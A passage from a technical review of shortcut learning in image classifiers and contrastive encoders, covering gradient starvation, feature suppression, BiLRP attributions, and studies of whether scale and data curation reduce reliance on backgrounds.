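a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂² > 0.

For a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. A feature that is right 95% of the time has μ = 1.64, and one that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28. By this formula, the less accurate feature has more influence once it is about 1.3 times as available as the more accurate one.

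The analysis starts from the formula for random ReLU layers that also explains the cone effect, and uses it to predict which features training will use. Because the analysis relies on several approximations, and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure, it gives the direction of the bias but provides little information about its size.

Recent theory suggests that availability and predictivity are harder to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) studies shortcuts through the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network as a linear function of its weights. In this approximation, the top eigenfunctions are the patterns that the network learns fastest. The paper's measure of availability rose as the shortcut became more strongly correlated with the right label. On Waterbirds, the measure could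 also miss a second shortcut that the network learned later than the first.

### Gradient starvation

Once a network has learned one feature, it may learn others more slowly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) observed that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones and called this effect "gradient starvation". A later paper, *Gradient Starvation*, takes its title from the term.

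The cause is cross-entropy, the standard training objective. For two classes, an example pushes on the weights with a strength of

1/(1 + eᵐ),

where m is the margin, the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one. The push fades as the margin grows, so examples that the network already classifies confidently have little further influence.

Take the cows and camels again, but suppose the shape is now right every time. At the start all margins are zero, and every photo pushes up the weight on shape with a strength of 0.5. Suppose the network learns about the ground first and gives it a weight of 2.94. The 95% of photos with matching ground then push with a strength of only 0.05, while the other 5% push with 0.95. The average push on the shape weight is

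0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095,

less than a fifth of its original strength. Half of it comes from the few photos with the wrong ground. In this simple case the shape would still win eventually, because those photos keep pushing until the network gets them right. The effect can last if training stops early, if a penalty keeps the weights small, or if the network memorises the exceptions.

Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated starvation with two classes of points on a plane, arranged in interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard changes to the method restored the curved boundary.

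When a very wide network is trained with a penalty on large weights and its learning of two features is coupled, making the stronger feature stronger provably reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

If large margins cause the problem, limiting the scores should help. On the celebrity photos, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, penalising extreme scores raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. This result came after tuning four settings, but it suggests that the photos contained enough information about hair colour for the network to do much better on its worst group.

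### How cross-entropy can favour a shortcut for good

Some networks still rely on a shortcut after very long training, which a delay in learning cannot explain. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reproduced this problem in a linear model. Each input had 300 numbers. One was the label, coded as 1 or −1. Another was an incidental feature, ten times as large, whose sign matched the label's 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise.

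The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. On new data, where the incidental feature matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 passes over the training set. A model that used only the number containing the label would have scored 100%.

When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, training with cross-entropy gradually turns its weights towards the maximum-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. (In this model the margin is the score multiplied by the label.)

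A small example shows why the shortcut can be cheaper by this standard. Relying on the perfect feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1. The incidental feature is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 is enough for the examples it gets right, at a cost of only 0.01. The exceptions now have a margin of −1, and each must gain 2 from somewhere. If there are 10 exceptions and 3,000 noise inputs, the model can memorise the noise patterns of the exceptions at an additional cost of about

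2² × 10/3,000 = 0.013.

Chance overlaps between the noise patterns require slightly larger weights, but the total stays far below 1, so the shortcut plus memorised noise is the smaller solution. The memorised noise doesn't help on new data, because the exceptions there have different noise.

Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin solution relies more on an incidental feature, the shortcut, than on the feature that predicts the label perfectly when exceptions to the shortcut make up less than a tenth of the training set, there are enough noise inputs for each exception, and the shortcut is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

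In the same setting, with fewer inputs than examples, a model that gives every training example the same margin must rely on the perfect feature alone. The researchers therefore tested four training objectives that discourage large margins. All four improved worst-group accuracy on two image datasets and one text dataset, although the researchers trained each model only twice. One of the four was the penalty from *Gradient Starvation*, which suggests that this penalty may work by evening out the margins.

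This seems to conflict with the theorem of Hermann and colleagues that linear networks have no bias towards more available features, but their inputs contained only the two features, without the separate noise a linear model would need to memorise the exceptions. Their analysis also did not use cross-entropy. The factor of ten in the experiment by Puli and colleagues is a difference in availability, and it creates a lasting bias in a linear model because the model can easily memorise the exceptions.

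Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only what a network learns early in training, and that it cannot explain a preference between two features that are both linear. Both objections apply to their example. The maximum-margin account is also limited, because its theorems assume a linear model and an essential feature that always predicts the label correctly. The second assumption fails when the animal in an image is blurred, and the log-odds calculation then matters again.

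### Are the essential features missing or only underweighted?

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network with a shortcut available often still learns the essential features, though these theories might suggest it never does. They took ResNet-50 networks already trained on ImageNet, trained them on Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, and tested them on the usual photos and on birds against plain grey.

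| Training photos | Worst-group accuracy, usual photos | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Against grey, all four networks recognised the birds almost equally well, even the one that had never seen a mismatched background. Results on the usual photos need some caution, because the network trained only on grey backgrounds (last row) could not have learned the shortcut, yet its worst-group accuracy was only 75.2%. Unfamiliar scenery can evidently cause a network to make errors even if it hasn't learned to associate land with landbirds.

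The researchers also kept the trained encoder and fitted a new last layer on a small set of photos in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. A new last layer can only reweight features that the encoder already computes, so the original layer must have given the essential features too little weight. The experiment with the reversible network supports a similar conclusion, since that network kept information that did not affect its class scores.

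To test harder cases, Kirichenko and colleagues revisited the images with a digit above another picture. When the digit always matched the label, networks misclassified every example in the worst group. Yet a simple classifier fitted to their internal features could still identify the lower picture well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. With cars and trucks, this worked only when the digit matched the label at most 99% of the time. The essential feature was therefore hard to recover when the shortcut was both perfect and much simpler.

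Part of the success on Waterbirds comes from pretraining on ImageNet. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted a new last layer to a ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was already 88.2%. Training the encoder on Waterbirds raised this to only 92.9%. Networks that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and on satellite images. Training on Waterbirds therefore largely preserved bird features that the network already had, and preserving them is easier than learning them while a shortcut is available.

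*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent. The network learns the spurious feature quickly but barely learns the essential one.

Underweighting in the last layer also explains only part of the preference for texture. On images whose shape and texture indicate different objects, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer to pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

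### Do people take shortcuts?

Animals and people take shortcuts as well. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats appeared to see subtle differences in colour until the experimenters controlled for odour. Similarly, students who memorise a book can do well on a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject.

In object recognition, however, people depend less on incidental features than networks do. According to studies that Geirhos and colleagues cite, people recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, but their answers change much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. People also name solid objects mainly by shape, whereas a typical network classifies a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant.

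Gaurav Malhotra, Benjamin Evans and Jeffrey Bowers (2020), cited by Hermann and colleagues, found in an experiment that networks classified images by single pixels that indicated the class, rather than by the larger content of the image.

People bring a preference for shape to a task rather than learning it from the task's labels, and this preference settles many cases that the training examples leave open. A network's design can do the same for some features. The network that sorted stars and moons by location was fully connected, meaning it had separate weights for every position in the image. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, could not have taken that shortcut.

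## What do image-similarity models match on?

Training can reward incidental features even without labels. Many image-search encoders learn by contrastive training, in which someone still has to choose which pairs to pull together. That choice determines what counts as similar.

### How two crops define similarity

SimCLR, a contrastive method for photographs, takes two random crops from each photo and randomly alters their colours. It treats the two results, called views, as a matching pair, and uses views of the other photos in the same training batch as non-matching examples. CLIP's matching pairs are images and their captions.

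For a view with embedding z whose partner has embedding z′, training reduces the loss

−ln [ e^(cos(z, z′)/τ) / Σₖ e^(cos(z, zₖ)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over the partner and all the non-matching views, and τ is the temperature. This is the cross-entropy of a classifier that has to pick the partner out of a line-up, so training rewards whatever helps to pick it out. Two crops of a cow in a meadow may both show the cow, but they almost certainly share the grass and the light. If one crop misses the cow altogether, grass is all they have in common, and training pulls a picture of a cow towards a picture of grass.

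Captions work in much the same way. "A cow in a meadow" makes the meadow part of the match, and even "a cow" encourages the model to match on the meadow if most cows in the collection stand in one. The shared feature may also be invisible to people. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) examines traces that cameras and image processing leave in embeddings, and reports that the traces' effect depends on how strongly they correlate with what the images show.

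### Feature suppression

An encoder that can find the partner from one easy feature gains little by learning others. This is called feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) measured it in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, using images whose features they could control. In one experiment, each image contained two handwritten digits, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. After training the network, they fitted a simple classifier to its internal features and tested whether the classifier could identify a 20-pixel digit.

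| Width of the other digit | Supervised network | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 16.5% |
| 40 pixels | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 16.5% |

Accuracy on the larger digit stayed above 97% throughout. SimCLR did as well with eight digits of equal size as with one, so clutter did not cause the problem. In the supervised experiments by Hermann and colleagues, a larger shape had too much influence on the answer. Here, rewarding the easy feature made the model excessively invariant to the smaller shape, which almost vanished from its features.

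Chen and colleagues also printed handwritten digits over ImageNet photos. As they used more distinct digit images, SimCLR's features became better at identifying the digits and worse at identifying the objects in the photos. The accuracy of a supervised network hardly changed. In a third experiment, they gave each image a random number, stored in extra channels alongside the colour channels and identical in both views. A random number of only a few bits stopped the network from learning anything useful about the picture, regardless of batch size or loss variant.

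Such a number is harmful partly because an encoder can narrow the line-up by reading it alone. If the line-up has 1,024 candidates and the number has b bits, about 1,024/2^b candidates remain, which is 64 for four bits and one for ten. Each further bit halves the list, so the line-up would have to double to keep the rest of the picture equally useful. Chen and colleagues observed this exponential growth and believe that it explains the failure. It can't be the whole explanation, because by this count a few bits still leave dozens of candidates that only the rest of the picture could separate. It probably also matters that the number is easy to read. A network trained to reconstruct its input, a task that needs every feature, suffered much less.

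According to *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021), an encoder can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss whether it ignores any given feature or distinguishes its values. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) reports that contrastive training also has many local minima that discard significant information, even when the embedding has many dimensions.

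Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their images are not realistic, so these experiments show that suppression can be complete but don't measure how often it is. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) connects suppression to the unreasonably high similarities that CLIP gives to some images with different meanings. If that is right, some of the CLIP-blind pairs described earlier may arise because training never required the features that distinguish the two images.

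### When do altered views separate content from style?

A more encouraging theorem comes from *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), which describes an image as x = f(c, s). The content c is everything that always stays the same between two views, and the style s is everything that may change, so the other view is x̃ = f(c, s̃).

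Let g be a smooth encoder whose output has exactly as many numbers as the content, each between 0 and 1. The theorem says that if g minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

then g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. E is the average over pairs of views, and H is the entropy, which is largest when the outputs spread evenly over all possible values. In other words, the embedding contains all of the content and none of the style. The contrastive loss approximates this objective when there are many non-matching examples.

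The proof uses the squared-distance term to exclude style, since any output that depended on style would differ between the two views and raise the distance. It uses the entropy term to keep content. The outputs of an encoder that ignored part of the content would have lower entropy, because the encoder would be a smooth function of too few variables to fill the output space, just as a smooth curve cannot fill a square. Another result shows that an encoder can suppress features and still reach the minimum. This seems compatible with the proof, because that result also covers functions that need not be smooth.

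The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Every image determines its content and style, and f and its inverse are smooth.
- The content and style variables are continuous, and practically every combination of them can occur.
- Altering a view never changes the content.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and the possible changes include all sufficiently small ones.
- The encoder reaches the global minimum, with unlimited data.

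Photographs with natural backgrounds pose two problems for this theory. First, the theory defines content as whatever the alterations leave unchanged, even if it isn't essential to a task. Cropping and recolouring never move a cow from a meadow to a desert, so the meadow stays largely constant between views and counts as content. The theorem then implies that an ideal encoder will keep it. Second, if the collection has no cows on sand, some combinations of content and style never occur, which violates one of the theory's assumptions.

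The researchers tested the theory on computer-rendered scenes containing one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a cow. They trained encoders on differently altered views, then tried to predict each scene's properties from the embeddings. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and guessing the object at random would score about 0.14.

| How the views were made | Object class | Background colour |
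|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With crops alone, the encoder kept the background colour perfectly and lost most or all of the information about the object. The theorem doesn't predict this loss, since the object's class was the same in both views. When the researchers moved the object within the scene and re-rendered it instead of cropping the picture, the embedding kept both the class (1.00) and the background colour (0.97), as the theorem requires. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that editing the finished picture changes several properties at once and introduces new variation that the encoder can use in place of the class.

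Combining crops with colour distortion solved the problem in these scenes, but their backgrounds differed only in hue. A meadow is still recognisable after its colours change because the grass keeps its texture.

### Dividing a score among pairs of features

Dividing a trained encoder's similarity score among the parts of the two images can show what it matches on. Grouping the entries of the embedding, as with the toy encoder, doesn't work for a real one. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduces BiLRP, a method that traces the score back to the input and assigns a share of it to each pair of features, one from each image.

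As a small example, suppose two photos each show a person and a fish, both with strength 1. The embedding has two entries, 2 × person + fish and fish alone. Both photos then have the embedding (3, 1), and their dot product is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. BiLRP starts by dividing each entry among the features that produced it. The 3 splits into 2 for the person and 1 for the fish, and the 1 belongs entirely to the fish. For each entry, it then multiplies every share from one photo by every share from the other. Adding up the products over the entries gives this table:

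| | Person in photo 2 | Fish in photo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person in photo 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Fish in photo 1 | 2 | 2 |

The four numbers add up to 10, and the match between the two fish accounts for only 2 of them.

In a deep network, BiLRP divides each entry layer by layer. If unit k has a share Rₖ, a unit j in the layer below receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼρ(wⱼₖ) / Σᵢ aᵢρ(wᵢₖ)] Rₖ,

where aⱼ is the output of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k, and ρ(w) = w + γ·max(w, 0). A positive γ gives extra influence to positive weights. With γ = 0, the method reduces to a calculation with second derivatives, which are very noisy in deep networks. BiLRP traces each entry of the embedding separately for the two images and combines the results only at the end. This avoids having to track every pair of units in every layer.

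Eberle and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks without biases, the shares add up exactly to the score. Most encoders in use have biases, so for them the sum is only approximate. The shares also describe the raw dot product, which includes the common component responsible for the cone effect. A large share does not prove that the score, or a classifier's answer, would change if the feature were absent. Testing that requires altering the image or the network.

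### Text, logos and people

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, a 2024 preprint by Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, uses both kinds of test. A Clever Hans effect is a right answer reached for the wrong reasons. The researchers applied BiLRP to CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Like SimCLR, Barlow Twins compares two crops of a photo, but it needs no non-matching examples. The researchers then fitted simple classifiers to the embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish.

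BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity between two photos of garbage trucks to a text logo in the lower left corner of both. For photos of people holding fish, CLIP matched mainly the faces, while the other two encoders matched mainly the bodies. To measure the consequences, Kauffmann and colleagues pasted a logo into every truck photo and tested the fish classifiers separately on photos with and without people.

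| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The truck result is convincing evidence that the logo changed CLIP's answers, and not only the attribution. Only CLIP lost much accuracy, and in 55.1% of its errors on the photos with logos, it wrongly identified a garbage truck, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. CLIP's accuracy on these photos returned to 85.0% when the researchers removed the five feature maps that responded most to text.

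The fish result is less clear. The photos with people came disproportionately from certain classes, so the researchers reweighted the classes to remove that link. All four encoders did better on the original photos than on either subset. Accuracy on the full set would normally fall between the accuracies on its two subsets, so the reweighting must account for some of the drop. SimCLR was as accurate with people as without. Barlow Twins was 5.5 points worse with people, which is the best evidence in the table that people in the photos misled an encoder. SimCLR's errors suggest that people misled it too. On photos with people, more than 70% of the errors made by SimCLR and Barlow Twins were wrong assignments to the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

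Even with a person in every photo, classifiers using these embeddings picked the right fish out of 16 at least 75% of the time. The embeddings must therefore contain a good deal of information about the fish, so Kauffmann and colleagues go too far in describing the encoders as unresponsive to fish features. But this information contributes little to the similarity score, and a similarity search cannot reweight the features as a classifier can, so its results may be worse than the classifiers' accuracies suggest.

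The most worrying example is a classifier that Kauffmann and colleagues built to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It used embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. All 2,597 scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were negative, while a public collection on GitHub supplied 342 positive and 193 negative scans. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative scans, was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the GitHub scans. It labeled every NIH scan in the test set correctly, but it labeled 40% of the negative GitHub scans positive.

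BiLRP traced the similarity of positive scans to written annotations on the images. An analysis of the classifier found that it also used annotations, mainly marks in the upper right corner, as evidence against COVID-19. The negative GitHub scans didn't have the same marks as the NIH scans, which would explain why the classifier so often classified them as positive.

The 40% figure is based on only 25 scans, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%. The cause is also less certain than in the truck experiment, because the researchers did not retest after removing the annotations or the encoder's response to them. The way they combined the collections meant that about 94% of the negative training scans came from the NIH, so any classifier would have gained by recognising the source. The encoder made the annotations easy to use for this. Other medical classifiers have learned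 similar shortcuts.

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these errors come less from the data than from the training method. Matching two crops of the same picture favours a person in the middle, who appears in both, and matching images to captions favours text and faces. The differences between encoders fit this explanation. But CLIP was also trained on different data, a large collection of captioned images from the internet, so comparing it with the other encoders does not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

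The preprint reports a related fault in factory inspection, where a system flags a product if its image differs too much from images of intact ones. One such system compared pixels directly, and part of its score came from fine background noise. When the researchers shrank the images with a better method, which smooths out such noise, the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%. The system uses no deep encoder, so neither contrastive training nor the cone effect can explain this. Any distance measure counts all variation in its input unless its design prevents this.

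### Comparing only the object

*Are These the Same Apple?* (2023) sets a stricter test for similarity, in which a measure must respond to an object's own properties and not to its pose, lighting or surroundings. Its dataset, CUTE, contains about 18,000 images of 180 objects in 50 categories. Studio photos show each object in 24 poses under four kinds of lighting, and other photos show it in ordinary indoor and outdoor settings. Ten of the categories have ten objects each, so the dataset can test whether a measure tells one apple from another, not only apples from bananas.

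The benchmark's baseline, foreground feature averaging, keeps the encoder but changes what goes into the comparison. Instead of combining the vectors of all the patches in an image, it averages only those of patches that show the object. Suppose the object fills a quarter of the patches, and its vector is at a right angle to the scene's and equally long. Averaging all the patches gives two photos of the same object in unrelated scenes a cosine of

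0.25² / (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.10,

while two unrelated objects in the same scene get 0.90. Averaging only the object's patches would change these scores to 1 and 0.

In a real encoder, the layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of apple may include information about the table. The method requires the object's location, and it can't remove the effects of lighting and pose, because these alter the object's own patches. It also can't restore details that the encoder has discarded.

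### Agreement with human judgements

Networks' similarity scores still match human judgement quite well in many tests. In 2018 Richard Zhang and colleagues showed people a small image and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. Distances between deep networks' features predicted the answers better than older formulas did, even when the networks were trained without labels. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues later compared networks with people at picking the odd one out of three pictures. They found that a network's training data and objective affected its agreement with people much more than its size or design did, and that a linear transformation of the embeddings, fitted to human choices, improved agreement substantially. In 2025 they reported training a model to imitate human judgements and using it to adjust other vision models, which then agreed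 better with people on several kinds of similarity task.

High agreement is compatible with matching on the background, however. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, and 90% of each stand on their usual ground. People judge whether two photos show the same animal, while an encoder compares only the ground. The two agree whenever both photos are typical or both are unusual, which happens for

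0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

of random pairs. If each animal stood equally often on grass and sand, agreement would fall to 50%. The same limit applies to training on human judgements, which can teach an encoder to prefer the animal to the ground only if enough of the judged pictures set the two against each other.

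## Do larger models and better data remove the reliance on incidental features?

Larger vision-language models are almost always better at naming objects, but not reliably better at ignoring incidental features. The broadest evidence comes from *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), which tested 194 publicly available models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model classified photos by comparing them with class names, as CLIP does, without any training on the task. The results therefore mostly concern incidental features that the models' original training on captioned images rewarded them for using.

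The researchers measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two other datasets, CelebA and UrbanCars. In CelebA's celebrity photos, gender is incidental to hair colour. In UrbanCars, the incidental features are the background and a second object. The table gives the rank correlation of each accuracy measure with model size and training set size.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
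|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

ImageNet accuracy is also only weakly correlated (0.27) with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on their worst UrbanCars groups.

Large models often differ from small ones in design and training data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. Its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

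Larger models were not reliably better on UrbanCars, but their average loss of 4.2 points is weak evidence that size does harm. The larger model did better in 12 of the 26 pairs and worse in 13. The differences have a standard deviation of about 24 points, so the average would have a standard error of nearly 5 points even if the pairs were independent, which they are not, because many share a model. The loss also comes entirely from two related model families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, whose nine pairs average −14.9 points, while the other 17 pairs average +1.5.

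### What UrbanCars measures

Each UrbanCars image is a composite of a car, a city or countryside background, and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model must classify the car as an urban or a country type. The two types of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups. A model that ignored both incidental features, the background and the second object, should classify a given type of car about equally well across all their combinations.

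A model can have low worst-group accuracy for other reasons, such as the class names. Sarridis and colleagues avoided the words "urban" and "country", which also describe the backgrounds, and instead used "compact", "sports" and "sedan" for urban cars and "truck", "jeep" and "pickup" for country cars. The model still has to assign a car that fits none of these six names to one of the two classes.

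Suppose a model is unaffected by the surroundings but biased towards the country names, so that it labels 95% of country cars and 50% of urban cars correctly. Its worst-group accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, even though it uses no incidental feature. The cone effect could contribute to this bias, because a class name gets a higher score for every photo if its embedding lies closer to the direction that all photos share.

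The wording appears to matter. With 80 different phrasings, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19. Differences in how models interpret the names might also explain some of the large swings between related models, such as the drop from 82.4% for one SigLIP2 model to 34.4% for the next larger one.

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds is another weakness, because it lowered accuracy in the ImageNet-9 experiments even when the new background suited the object. Comparing UrbanCars groups with one another partly avoids this problem because every UrbanCars image is a composite. Sarridis and colleagues grouped the images by which incidental features conflicted with the car, and again measured the correlation between accuracy and model size.

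| What conflicts with the car | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Second object | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

They suggest that larger models use context more, which helps when the context agrees with the car but becomes unreliable when it doesn't. However, a conflicting background alone hardly changed the correlation with size. Most of the decline came from the second object, possibly because larger models are also better at recognising the cow.

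### How much does better data help?

Sarridis and colleagues consider training data a more dependable influence than model size. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection of about two billion captioned images, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Models trained on a web crawl of 2.5 billion images, which the paper describes as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. The paper attributes this gap of almost 25 points to curation alone.

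Other averages in the same paper contradict that. DFNDR-2B adds a step called dataset reinforcement to the filtering method behind an earlier collection, DFN-2B. Models trained on DFN-2B averaged only 62.8%, so most of the gap probably comes from the extra step or from differences between the models. CommonPool-1B, which is unfiltered, and DataComp-1B, a filtered collection of the same size from the same source, allow a closer comparison. Models trained on each averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On other benchmarks, the models trained on filtered data did much better, averaging 77.3% rather than 54.0% on ImageNet and 81.1% rather than 52.7% on CelebA's worst group. These averages cover different sets of models, so they cannot settle the question either.

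The benefit of more data may also have a limit. CommonPool comes in four sizes:

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

The last increase, almost 13-fold, brought no improvement on UrbanCars. At the low end, a model with an ImageNet accuracy of 3.8% recognises very little, so its failures on UrbanCars reveal little about whether it relies on backgrounds. Such weak models may account for much of the 0.41 correlation between data and robustness.

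Finer image detail seemed to help somewhat. Reducing a transformer encoder's patch size from 32 to 16 pixels raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars in six of seven matched comparisons, by 6.8 points on average. On CelebA, the same change lowered it by 1.6 points.

### CounterAnimal and its critics

An earlier test gave a more favourable picture of large models. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a set of about 13,000 unedited photos of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist. The researchers labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran one CLIP model on the photos. For each animal, they put photos with the background on which the model was most accurate in an "easy" group and photos with the background on which it was least accurate in a "hard" group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears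 on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

In the table below, B, L and bigG are encoder sizes, from smallest to largest, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. The first row is the model used to select the photos.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| CLIP B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points |
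| CLIP L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points |
| CLIP bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points |
| CLIP L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 points |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger encoders and cleaner data make CLIP more robust, but that more data alone does not. From B/16 to bigG/14, the error rate fell from 26.8% to 12.4% on easy photos and from 46.8% to 23.0% on hard ones. However, the relative gap grew slightly, with the error rate on hard photos rising from about 1.7 times the rate on easy ones to 1.9 times. Wang and colleagues report that larger models keep their advantage after a fitted trend is used to account for overall accuracy. *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were better at telling true members of a class from misleading images.

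Wang and colleagues also found that networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than many CLIP models. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the CLIP models, because the researchers chose the photos based on one CLIP model's failures, and other CLIP models are likely to share some of them. They did this deliberately, because earlier tests had relied on the failures of ImageNet networks.

In a separate experiment, CLIP was trained further on images in which each of nine kinds of object had a particular background colour 80% of the time. CLIP's own training objective gave no real advantage over ordinary supervised training when the background colours changed. Captions that named the colour as well as the object did not help either.

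The main objection to CounterAnimal is that a drop in accuracy may not come from the background. The easy flamingos are on water and the hard ones are against the sky, where a flamingo is usually flying and has a different outline. For vultures, the sky is the easy background, with 87.8% accuracy compared with 41.8% in trees. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot fully explain the gaps. However, *SwordBench* (2026) still presents the drop as evidence that CLIP relies partly on the background.

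### Separating background errors from other errors

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to measure how many of CLIP's errors the background causes. Their method scores the importance of each region of an image as follows:

1. Group the encoder's patch vectors into a few clusters of similar patches, such as fur, grass and sky.
2. Block the encoder from using the patches in one cluster, and measure how far the cosine similarity between the image and the class name falls.
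3. Repeat this for every cluster, and divide each fall by the sum of all the falls.

To classify an error, the researchers applied the method to the wrong class CLIP had chosen. They counted the error as background-driven if the important regions overlapped mainly with the background, which they outlined with another program. They then used GPT-4o, a chat model, to identify which of the remaining errors were confusions between classes that look alike, such as two kinds of ape. To check the method, they replaced the regions it ranked highest with noise, and CLIP's accuracy fell faster than when they replaced the regions ranked highest by any rival method they tested.

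On CounterAnimal, a CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background drove 6.2% of the errors on the easy set and 7.3% on the hard set. That is 2.0% and 3.4% of the photos in each set, so background-driven errors account for only 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two error rates. Confusions between similar classes were much more common.

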